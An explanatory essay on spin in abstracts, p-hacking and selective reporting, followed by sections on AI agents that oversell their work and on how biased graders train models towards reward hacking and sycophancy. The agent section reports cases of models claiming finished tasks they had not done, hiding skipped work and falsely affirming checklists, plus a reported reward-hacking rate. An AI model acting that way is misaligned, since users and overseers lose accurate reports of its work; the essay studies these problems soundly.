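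Other studies found rates far outside this range. Muller and colleagues found spin in only 26% of the abstracts of 119 trials, also from highly ranked journals and published only a few years earlier. At the other extreme, *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* also counted an abstract as spun if it didn't mention adverse events, and 90% of the abstracts left them out. Leaving out harms is a fault, but a different one from presenting a failed trial as a success. A 2017 systematic review that van Hoesel cites found rates in abstracts from 9.6% to 83.6%, and he attributes the spread mostly to differences in definitions and fields. Anyone who quotes a rate of spin should therefore say what the researchers counted.

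The rates for failed trials also don't apply to research in general, because there is less reason to spin a trial that reached significance on its primary outcome. One form of spin in studies without random assignment is to claim that a treatment caused an improvement when the design can only show that the two went together. Lazarus, Haneef and Ravaud (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, examined 128 such studies and found this kind of claim in 53% of the abstracts and at least one example of spin in 84%.

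Yuan and Tan's *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research* examined 423 studies of medical AI tools published in 2023. In 56% of them, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results, and 24% recommended clinical use without testing the tool on outside data in the same study. Some of the paper's other signs of spin are less convincing. For example, it counts qualifiers such as "might", which often make a claim more accurate.

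### Whether it changes readers' minds

Boutron's group tested this in a randomised trial called SPIIN, published in 2014. They took abstracts of cancer trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or one without. The clinicians had written up trials, worked on them as investigators or reviewed French grant applications. The table gives their mean ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, as reported in The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

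| Rating | With spin | Without spin | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the treatment (primary outcome) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Rigour of the trial | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Importance of the study | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| Interest in another trial of the treatment | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.061 |

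Spin made the treatment look slightly better. The confidence interval for the difference in rated benefit runs from 0.07 to 1.35, and even readers of the spun abstracts rated the benefit well below the middle of the scale on average.

However, clinicians rated the trial as less rigorous when the abstract was spun, perhaps because spun abstracts often leave out the primary outcome or its result. If so, they noticed that something was wrong with the report and still had a better opinion of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full article. This helps an author who wants an editor's attention, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will find the missing result.

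Later experiments gave less clear results. *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) used ten abstracts of trials of behavioural treatments for depression and 190 clinicians and clinical researchers. Spin raised the perceived effectiveness of the treatment by an estimated 0.53, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.07. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.8, too close to 1 to favour either an effect or no effect. This is not evidence that spin is harmless, since the interval includes an effect twice as large as the estimate.

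Seeing the primary result in the abstract may protect readers from spin. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes a Japanese trial with primary care physicians, in which the researchers added the primary outcome and its result to abstracts that had failed to report them properly. Readers could then compare the conclusion with the result without leaving the abstract. Overall, overstating the conclusion made no difference to how valid the physicians thought it was. The trial tested a slightly different question from SPIIN, so the two don't contradict each other, but its finding suggests that leaving out the primary result misleads readers more than an enthusiastic last sentence does.

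In a further analysis of the same trial, Tsujimoto and colleagues looked at who had spotted the overstatements. Physicians who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of giving an overstated conclusion a low score. But they also gave lower scores to conclusions that were not overstated, so part of their apparent skill came from scoring more harshly in general. A judge who distrusts every abstract will catch most of the spin but will also treat honest authors unfairly.

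Many people now get research findings from summaries written by language models. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested whether 22 models could detect spin in abstracts.

### What referees do about it

Referees read the whole manuscript and ought to notice when the abstract doesn't match it. In 2016, Lazarus's group published a study of the referee reports for 128 non-randomised studies, from the same journals and years as their earlier sample. Referees found at least one example of spin in 55% of the manuscripts. They pointed out 123 examples in all, and authors completely deleted 82 (67%).

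Referees did much worse with the conclusions of the abstract, where they failed to identify spin in 76% of the reports. This may be because they concentrate on the methods and results and treat the abstract as a formality. Readers can't assume that a peer-reviewed abstract matches its paper.

Some referees also asked for spin, which makes a paper less accurate. They did so for 19 of the 128 articles (15%), and the authors added it in 11 of those. Authors also removed about two-thirds of the examples of spin that referees objected to. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts articles and the other counts examples, and 19 articles is a small number. Still, many authors seem to do what the referee asks whether it makes the paper more accurate or less, much like the authors in Bedeian's survey who made changes they thought were wrong.

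Stricter review seems to remove more spin. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US research funder, must publish a final report on every project it funds. Because PCORI can't reject a report, its editors keep sending it back until it meets their standards. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) examined 64 of these reports. Reviewers or editors had found spin in 55 of them. The authors addressed the comments on 47 of the 55, either by changing the report (38) or by giving a reasonable explanation of why no change was necessary (9).

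The published reports may still have contained spin. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues only checked whether authors had responded to the comments, and they were lenient. In one case, they counted it as a success when a reviewer asked for a warning in the abstract and the authors put it in the discussion instead.

The same projects also led to articles in ordinary journals. The funder's comments about spin were relevant to 44 of these articles, and 27 of the 44 (61%) contained the spin that the reviewers had criticised. Most of the articles in the study had appeared before the authors received the comments, so they couldn't have used them. But spin was almost as common in articles that journals accepted afterwards (58%) as in those accepted before (63%). Authors seem to have corrected the version that the funder was judging and left the claim unchanged elsewhere. A careful report from a funder therefore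 doesn't guarantee that the journal article is equally careful.

### Spin need not be deliberate

Spin doesn't require an intention to mislead. Boutron and colleagues define it as a set of reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", and Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, write that authors may spin their findings consciously or unconsciously. Someone who has spent five years on a treatment and expects it to work will easily see a result that narrowly misses significance as encouraging. Others have learned to write abstracts by reading spun ones. Van Hoesel prefers the term spin "practices", because "strategies" suggests a plan.

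Two studies that he cites found no significant relation between spin and industry funding or non-financial conflicts of interest. Since there is no easy way to guess who will use spin, the judge has to compare every paper's abstract with its results.

Authors sometimes play down benefits, and the line-by-line check works for these cases too. Hannah Barnett's *When Researchers Undermine Their Own Evidence* describes a 2026 study by O'Leary and colleagues of systematic reviews of socially controversial treatments, such as e-cigarettes for quitting smoking. Some review authors found evidence of benefit but discounted it in their conclusions, which O'Leary's team calls reverse spin. Barnett was writing for Drug Science, an advocacy group, and there can be good reasons to discount weak evidence. But if authors adapt their conclusions to what evaluators want to hear, we should expect some to play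 down results that their field finds unwelcome.

### AI agents that oversell their work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, such as writing and testing a program, then reports to the user. The user reads this report first and may never look at the work, just as many readers don't get past the abstract. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 blog post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. The author mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

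In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one part of a program continue while another waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The model did no testing, and the existing tests passed only because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model said it had kept the old code for compatibility. Like the 40 minutes of extra sleep, this was true but gave the wrong impression of the result. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, the model replied that it hadn't.

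Another agent was using an existing script to set up new computers. The script produced error messages, but the agent reported that the task was done. The author discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. Agents sometimes mentioned a gap in a limitations section, but worded it so that he couldn't tell they had simply skipped part of the task. He almost never saw an agent say it was unsure about the quality of its work.

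These problems mostly occurred on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. The author suspects training is responsible. If graders can't easily tell whether the work is complete, a model can earn a high score by leaving out the parts where it might visibly fail and not saying so. He doesn't think the models are following a deliberate plan, and compares their behaviour to motivated reasoning in people.

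This is one researcher's experience, supplemented by what other users told him. His specific cases are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but they don't show how often. He also used the models unusually, often letting them work for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and he says some of the failures may come from a lack of ability. Someone who uses an agent for routine programming and checks each step will probably see much less of this behaviour.

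The post reports that Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, engaged in reward hacking about 20% of the time on impossible tasks after clear instructions not to. We can't use this figure as a rate of overselling, because an agent can cheat and openly say so, or do honest work and exaggerate it. To measure overselling, researchers would need to do what Boutron's team did for trials. They could give agents tasks whose completion they can verify, and have two readers use a standard form to compare each report with the work. They would also need to update the results regularly, since the post's author gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be much smaller within a year.

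In the meantime, users can check an agent's report much as they would an abstract, with their original instructions in place of the primary outcome. For each instruction, they can look for evidence in the work itself, such as a changed file or a test result, and then see whether the report leaves anything out. Asking the agent directly whether it followed all the instructions also helps, because the author found that agents that hadn't would typically admit it at once. A yes is less reliable, because when he required agents to state that they had completed a checklist before they could stop, they sometimes said so falsely.

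## Checking the analysis: selective reporting and p-hacking by human authors

A reader can catch spin by comparing the abstract with the results section, because the disappointing result is still in the paper. That comparison won't help if the authors left the result out. Selective reporting means publishing some outcomes or analyses and leaving out others because of their results. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one because it reached statistical significance. An author who thinks referees want a clear result can use either to produce one, and the finished paper may look normal.

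### Why choosing among analyses produces false positives

The 5% threshold for significance applies to the p-value, the probability that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the treatment does nothing. A useless sleeping pill has a 5% chance of passing a single test at this threshold.

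The risk of a false positive grows with every further test, as it did with the six secondary outcomes of the sleeping pill trial. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Readers can allow for this if the pill's developers run ten tests and report them all. But if the developers report only the one with a significant result, readers see a p-value of, say, 0.03 and have no reason to suspect that the risk was 40%.

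Ten analyses of the same patients are rarely independent. People who sleep longer also tend to wake less often, so if the pill looks better on one measure by chance, it will probably look better on the other too. This overlap lowers the risk, to 5% if the ten measures are perfectly correlated, as with a single test, and to somewhere between 5% and 40% for ten ordinary measures.

An author's choices can raise the chance of a false positive even if he runs only one test. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) summarises Gelman and Loken's argument about a "garden of forking paths", where researchers make choices they would have made differently if the data had been different. For example, an author notices two placebo patients who slept unusually well and excludes them as outliers. He runs one test and honestly says so. But if those two patients had been taking the pill,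 he might have kept them, so his real chance of a false positive was above 5%. Asking authors how many tests they ran will therefore miss some of the problem.

### How far the error rate can rise

The best-known demonstration of p-hacking is *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which looked through roughly 30 psychology articles to see how researchers dealt with reaction times too fast to be genuine. Some excluded the fastest 2.5% of responses, and others excluded everything below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Any of these rules may be reasonable, so an author can pick the one that gives the best result and still defend it.

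To measure the effect of such freedom, they simulated 15,000 experiments in which the treatment did nothing. Each began with two groups of 20 people. The table shows how often at least one of the available analyses reached p < 0.05.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes (correlation 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
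| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

The first row also shows what correlation does. Three independent tests would have given 14.3%, but two related outcomes and their average gave 9.5%.

Many researchers think it is harmless to check the results while collecting data and stop once they are significant. In another simulation, the researcher started with 10 people per group, tested again each time he added one person to each group, and gave up at 50. He found a significant effect 22% of the time.

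Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment. They first reported that 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and that those who heard the Beatles were afterwards nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). This report was truthful and met the standards of the time. In the full version, they added that there were 34 students and a third song, that they checked the results after about every 10 participants, and that they had asked each participant roughly a dozen questions, including their political orientation and their father's age. The effect was significant only after controlling for father's age, and without that control p was 0.33.

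Their remedy was disclosure. Authors should decide in advance when to stop collecting data, collect at least 20 observations per group, list every measure and condition, and report the results with and without any exclusions or control variables. The paper became so well known that authors could cite it to deflect criticism. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) open a retrospective by quoting a 2012 article whose authors defend their small sample by citing *False-Positive Psychology* and arguing that a larger one could have biased the results towards a false positive. This is wrong, because a larger sample doesn't raise the false-positive rate if the researchers fix its size in advance. But a referee who didn't check the citation might well have been satisfied.

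The simulated 61% false-positive rate applies when there is no effect and the researcher uses every freedom available. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) objects that many articles cite the simulations as evidence that a large share of published findings are false. That share also depends on how many of the tested ideas are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, half of them true, and detect 80% of the true ones, giving 400 true positives. With honest testing, they would also get 25 false positives, so about 6% of their significant findings would be wrong. If everyone p-hacked to the full extent of the simulation, they would get about 305 false positives, and 43% of their significant findings would be wrong. The real figure depends on how often researchers p-hack, which the simulations don't measure.

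### How many researchers do it

For a survey published in 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and received 2,155 responses. They asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. They also asked respondents to guess how many colleagues had, and how many of those would admit it.

To encourage honesty, the researchers promised some respondents a donation to a charity of their choice, which would be larger the more truthful their answers were according to a scoring algorithm. This incentive raised admissions more for practices that are harder to defend. For example, 22.5% of those offered the donation admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others. The table gives the admission rates for the group with the incentive, and an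 estimate that combines them with the guesses about colleagues.

| Practice | Admitted | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 66.5% | 78% |
| Collecting more data after checking for significance | 58.0% | 72% |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 50.0% | 67% |
| Excluding data after seeing the effect of doing so | 43.4% | 62% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 35.0% | 54% |
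| Falsifying data | 1.7% | 9% |

These rates count people, not papers, so a psychologist who dropped an outcome once in a thirty-year career counts the same as one who does it every time. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, asked German psychologists whether they had ever done these things and how often. If 60% of researchers have done something and each did it in 5% of their studies, it affects only 3% of studies. They multiplied the two rates in this way and got estimates that were lower by orders of magnitude.

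John and colleagues also had some evidence on frequency. They asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices and let half of them answer on a scale from "never" to "frequently". When these people admitted to a practice, 64% of the answers were "once or twice" and only 10% were "frequently". They also admitted to more practices on average than people who could only answer yes or no (6.0 against 3.8), apparently because some people who had done something once or twice answered no. So the main survey probably undercounts the people who have ever done these things, and it gives little information about how often they do them. Fiedler and Schwarz's question about frequency is more useful for judging a single paper, although people may not remember their own habits accurately.

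Researchers also disagree about whether all of these practices are wrong. Respondents who admitted to leaving out measures rated the practice's defensibility 1.84 on average, on a scale where 2 means defensible. That may be self-justification, but a measure can also be irrelevant to the paper's question. *Encourage playing with data and discourage questionable reporting practices* argues that the fault lies in the reporting and suggests renaming the practices "questionable reporting practices". This seems right, because if someone tries twenty analyses and reports them all, the next researcher can test the most promising result on new data.

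### Whether referees reward the expected result

Authors have a reason to search for a particular result if referees judge papers by their results. In an early test of whether referees do this, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal referees to assess manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The referees agreed poorly with one another and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views.

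Emerson and colleagues (2010) did a larger test with two orthopaedic journals. They wrote up an invented randomised trial in two versions, a positive one in which the treatment made a difference and a no-difference one in which it didn't, and planted the same errors in both. They randomly assigned each of 238 referees to a version, and 210 returned a review. Of those who reviewed the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version. Referees of the positive version found an average of 0.41 planted errors, compared with 0.85 for the other group. Referees of the positive version also rated the methods more highly (8.24 against 7.53), though the methods sections were the same.

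A referee could reasonably think that a treatment that works is more interesting than one that doesn't. This might justify part of the gap in the recommendations, but it can't justify different ratings for identical methods. The referees seem to have looked less hard for mistakes when they liked the result. When the team first presented the findings, Science News' *Journal bias* interpreted them as a preference for novelty. That differs from Mahoney's finding, since a positive result can be new without being what the referee expected. Together, though, the two experiments suggest that the safest result for an author to submit is a positive one that fits the referee's theory.

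Politics can have a similar effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe two experiments on this. In the first, by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a study comparing the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building with that of other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the study higher when it found that the activists were better off. In the second, by Finseraas and colleagues, Norwegian researchers thought the same research design was better when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

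Evidence from real submissions is weaker. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports that manuscripts with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as those with negative ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.88. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96). Both intervals are compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one. Authors may also submit only their best negative studies, which would hide some of the bias. The experiments avoid this problem, and I would trust them more on whether referees favour positive results. But they measure recommendations, which an editor may not follow. Four in five referees also recommended the no-difference version, so an author with a well-designed trial and a null result has less reason to worry than he may think.

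### What authors submit before any referee has seen it

If authors p-hack in anticipation of what referees want, it should show in first submissions. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) uses submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a selective economics journal, from 2013 to 2018. The data cover 20,206 test statistics from the main results of 543 papers, and include both the first draft and the published version of the 162 accepted papers.

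The method is to look for a hump in the distribution of p-values just below 0.05. Across many honest studies, small p-values should be at least as common as slightly larger ones, and the frequency should change smoothly, so p = 0.049 should not be more common than p = 0.044. If there is a hump, someone has probably selected results for being significant.

Brodeur and colleagues found humps at the 5% and 10% thresholds in the first submissions. This journal's referees, who hadn't yet seen the papers, can't have caused the humps. The overall distribution also closely resembled that of published articles in 25 leading economics journals.

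The cause of the bunching is harder to identify. It looks much the same whether one author tried ten models and reported the best, or ten authors tried one model each and only the one with a significant result submitted a paper. In the second case, each analysis could be honest, but readers would still be misled. Authors in this field also usually try higher-ranked journals first, and some may have changed their main estimates to satisfy a referee there.

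Rounding makes the evidence weaker than it looks in the graphs. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, the ratio is exactly 2, just above the 1.96 needed for p < 0.05. But the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1.86 to 2.16. When Brodeur and colleagues allowed for this, they found virtually nothing in all but one of their formal tests for p-hacking in first submissions. The humps in the graphs kept their general shape, though, so rounding probably doesn't fully explain them.

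They then tracked the papers through the journal's review process. Editors rejected about two-thirds of the submissions in these years without review, and those papers had more bunching at the 10% threshold than the papers sent to referees. Among results close to that threshold, those in desk-rejected papers were about 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to be significant. Editors may have been suspicious of such results, or the papers may have been worse in other ways. Near the 5% threshold, by contrast, results were 5 to 8 points more likely to be significant in papers that referees liked than in papers they wanted to reject. With all the controls, neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Accepted and rejected papers had similar distributions overall, so review at this journal neither created nor removed the problem.

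The researchers surveyed economists who had published in leading journals about what they do before submitting a paper, and 143 completed the survey. Within the previous five years, 30% had stopped a study after finding null results and 27% had held back a paper for that reason. For at least one submission, 46% had reported only some of the outcomes they had explored, and 24% had changed their hypothesis to fit the results. On average, they rated the influence of statistical significance on editors and referees at 8 out of 10. Each additional point was associated with an 8 percentage point higher chance of having stopped or withheld a study.

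That is the best evidence here that authors have the evaluator in mind. It is only a correlation, and authors who abandon null results may exaggerate the journals' preferences to justify themselves. Brodeur and colleagues say the belief that journals strongly prefer significant results is false, and their data support this for the journal as a whole. But Emerson's trial, and to some extent the referee recommendations at this same journal, support the expectation that referees will like a significant result.

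Bunching alone also can't be used to rank fields by honesty. Marginal Revolution's *Which economic methods are in practice statistically more honest than others?* (2020) quotes an earlier paper by Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, which found more signs of selection in studies using instrumental variables, a way of estimating causal effects without random assignment, than in randomised trials. The post also quotes an opposing view, that more bunching just past 0.05 shouldn't make us consider a literature less trustworthy. One reason for caution is that imprecise methods put more results near the threshold even without selection, so the same amount of selection is easier to see.

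### Authors who find what they expect

An author may also search for a result because he believes it, with no referee in mind. This can produce the same paper, but it needs a different remedy, because telling referees to ignore results would remove only the motive to please them.

Researchers can bias their results without choosing between analyses. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, ran an experiment during recruitment for research jobs at an international economic organisation. Candidates did a programming task that made a simple mistake easy. The mistake led, at random, to either a plausible result or a surprising one, and candidates were more likely to catch it when the result was surprising. A researcher who behaves like this will correct the errors that go against his expectations and keep some of those that support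 them.

Breznau and colleagues (2022) tested how much results vary between analysts by giving 73 teams the same survey data and asking them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), who later gave the task to AI agents, report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a random sample of 20 teams, 22% of the statistical models showed a significant negative effect, 19% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed neither. The share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

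The teams had little reason to please a referee, because they were not writing separate articles and the other participants who graded their models saw a description of the method but not the results. Breznau and colleagues found that the researchers' characteristics, including their views, did not explain the differences. In an earlier project by Silberzahn and colleagues, which Allen and Peterson summarise, 29 teams analysed one dataset and got odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. Again, neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread.

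Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the immigration data and reached a different conclusion. Before the work began, the researchers on the teams had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. By their answers, 9 of the 71 teams in the reanalysis were anti-immigration and 31 were pro-immigration. The anti-immigration teams found negative and significant effects in 11.9% of their estimates, compared with 2.8% for the pro-immigration teams. After adjustment for the teams' disciplines and skills, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.085, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd. Five choices, such as whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as yearly arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of this difference.

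They argue that the original analysis missed the effect because it controlled for the teams' choice of model. If a team's views affect the result through the choice of model, holding the model constant hides the effect, just as comparing only drivers who went at the same speed would hide whether drivers in a hurry arrive earlier. This criticism is sound, but it doesn't prove that the teams' views affected their results.

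Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say there was no ideological bias. Borjas and Breznau had given each combination of disciplines its own term in the statistical model. If only one team has a particular combination, that term fits the team's average result perfectly, and the team can no longer affect the estimate for ideology. This effectively excluded four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl grouped the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect of ideology was no longer significant.

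Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* adds that the link appears only after controlling for discipline, and that there is no clear theoretical reason why this control should reveal it. Borjas and Breznau's own figures support the first point, since the average estimates before adjustment differed only slightly (0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams). A reader of the post raised a more basic objection, that it isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. Some libertarians, for example, favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes.

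Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. In another version of the reply, they point out that their critics have checked more than ten studies and found problems in all of them. That may be a reason to read the critics carefully, but we can't tell from it whether the four teams belong in the analysis. The original paper calls its evidence exploratory and has only nine anti-immigration teams, so a result that depends on four teams is too fragile to rely on. The wide range of answers from the same data is much better established than any link to the researchers' politics.

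### What a reader can check

The most direct check is to compare the paper with the plan. Trials usually have a public registration, and some other studies do too. The judge should first check that the authors registered the study before they saw the data, and then compare the registered primary outcome, measurement time, sample size and exclusion rules with those in the paper. If the sleeping pill trial planned to measure sleep after eight weeks in all 200 patients, and the paper reports sleep after four weeks in 186, the authors need to explain both changes. In a 2008 systematic review, Dwan and colleagues found that 40% to 62% of trials had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome between protocol and publication.

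A change from the plan may have a good explanation, such as a broken device or a mistake in the plan. A paper that matches its plan may still be p-hacked, because a plan that says only "we will measure sleep quality" allows almost anything. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, found less p-hacking in registered economics trials that had a complete analysis plan. Authors may still run more analyses than they planned. The human teams in the immigration project ran about 1.8 times as many models as their registered designs implied. Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known, remove the incentive to depart from the plan.

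Without a plan, the judge can look for missing outcomes by checking whether the results report everything the methods section says the researchers measured. If patients filled in a questionnaire about daytime mood and the results don't mention it, he should ask what it showed. Simmons and colleagues suggest that authors write that they collected "only" the listed measures, so that leaving one out makes the statement false. The judge can also ask for the result without a control variable or with the excluded patients put back. Comparing the methods with the results fails when the authors have removed the outcome from both sections. The first report of the Beatles experiment didn't mention the third song at all, so nobody could have found it by reading the report.

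If a paper or a literature contains many studies, readers can check it with a p-curve, which shows how the significant p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If the effects are real, most will be well below 0.025. If there is no effect and the only problem is selective publication, they will be spread evenly, because every p-value is then equally likely. P-hacking tends to push them towards 0.05, since researchers often stop searching once they get a p-value below it.

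Suppose a paper reports three studies with p-values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.045. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 11% of significant results would fall between 0.025 and 0.05, and the chance that all three do is about 1 in 750. If there were no effect and the authors published only significant results, the chance would be 1 in 8. These p-values are a good reason to want a replication, but small studies of a real effect also produce such values fairly often. A p-curve based on three studies may also change if the judge picks a different p-value from one of them. A persistent p-hacker can keep going until he reaches 0.01, and in a large literature a few strong effects can make the p-curve look sound even if many other results were hacked.

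A specification curve shows more directly how much a result depends on the choice of analysis. Someone with the data runs every defensible combination of outcomes, exclusions and control variables, and plots the estimates in order of size. If the sleeping pill helps in 95 of 100 analyses, the published one probably wasn't chosen just because it was favorable. If it helps in six, the authors should explain why those six are the right ones. Ordinary robustness checks are a smaller version of this, and 52 of the 56 papers that the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published in 2023 reported some. But authors can also be selective about which checks they report.

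A full specification curve requires the data and often several days of work, which few referees will do. Its result also depends on who decides which analyses are defensible. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 on the same data and found a significant effect in only three, the published model and two close variants. Most of the 883 models shared the choices the critics objected to, so their agreement added little evidence. Before counting how many analyses agree, a judge should find out which choice affects the result most and whether there was a good reason for it.

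## How a grader's reward trains a model to please the grader

Training a model on a grader's scores is a form of selection, similar to an author running twenty analyses and publishing only the one with the most significant result. But each round of training also changes what the model will write in the next round, and a training run has hundreds of rounds.

### The training loop

Training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes perhaps 16 answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The training program then makes answers that score above the group's average slightly more probable and those that score below it slightly less probable.

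Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount a grader adds to a score for features that don't make the answer better, such as length or a confident tone. Noise is random variation. For example, a grader might give an answer 6 points today but would have given it 7 yesterday. The table shows an invented group of four answers and leaves out noise.

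| Answer | Quality | Bias | Score | Score minus average score | Quality minus average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fairly accurate, long and confident | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| B: accurate and plain | 7 | 0 | 7.0 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| C: poor, long and confident | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| D: poor and plain | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

Answer A is one point worse than B, but the grader scores it half a point higher. Training therefore pushes the model towards A twice as hard as towards B. Without the grader's bias, it would have pushed five times as hard towards B as towards A. Training still does some good, because it pushes the model towards B and hardest away from D. A model can get better and more ingratiating at the same time, so an improvement in quality doesn't show that the grader's bias had no effect.

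Only score differences within the group matter. A grader who adds 1.5 points to every answer does no harm, because the average rises by the same amount. Noise does limited harm. If it has a standard deviation of one point per answer, A beats B in about 64% of comparisons instead of all of them. Over many rounds the noise largely cancels out, because it favours A in some and B in others, but the bias doesn't cancel out because it always favours A.

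Even a small bias can have a large effect, because each round of training starts from the model the last one produced. Suppose one answer in 100 has the style the grader likes, and each round raises the odds of that style by 10%. After 50 rounds, about 54% of answers have it, and after 100 rounds more than 99% do. Real training is less regular. It also can't spread a style the model never produces, because the grader never scores it.

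### Early studies with human raters

The first good evidence that this happens dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns models that are now obsolete. At the time, developers mostly relied on human raters to compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Asking people about every answer during training would have taken too long, so developers trained a second model, called a preference model, to predict the raters' choices, and used its predictions as the score. If the raters liked answers that agreed with them, the preference model could learn to score those answers higher, and the model being trained could then learn to agree with people.

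Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants were sycophantic. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

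The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

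Preference models had the same weakness. Sharma's team generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. When they added a request for the truth to the conversation, the answers it scored highest were more truthful. But selecting more strongly for a high score increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others, so the preference model wasn't simply rewarding agreement.

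Later work supports a weaker version of this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of ratings, including the one Sharma's team used, and took into account whether the user was right. The answers people preferred validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Raters who prefer an assistant that agrees with a correct statement aren't teaching it to flatter. The bias seems to depend on the subject, the user and the instructions to the raters.

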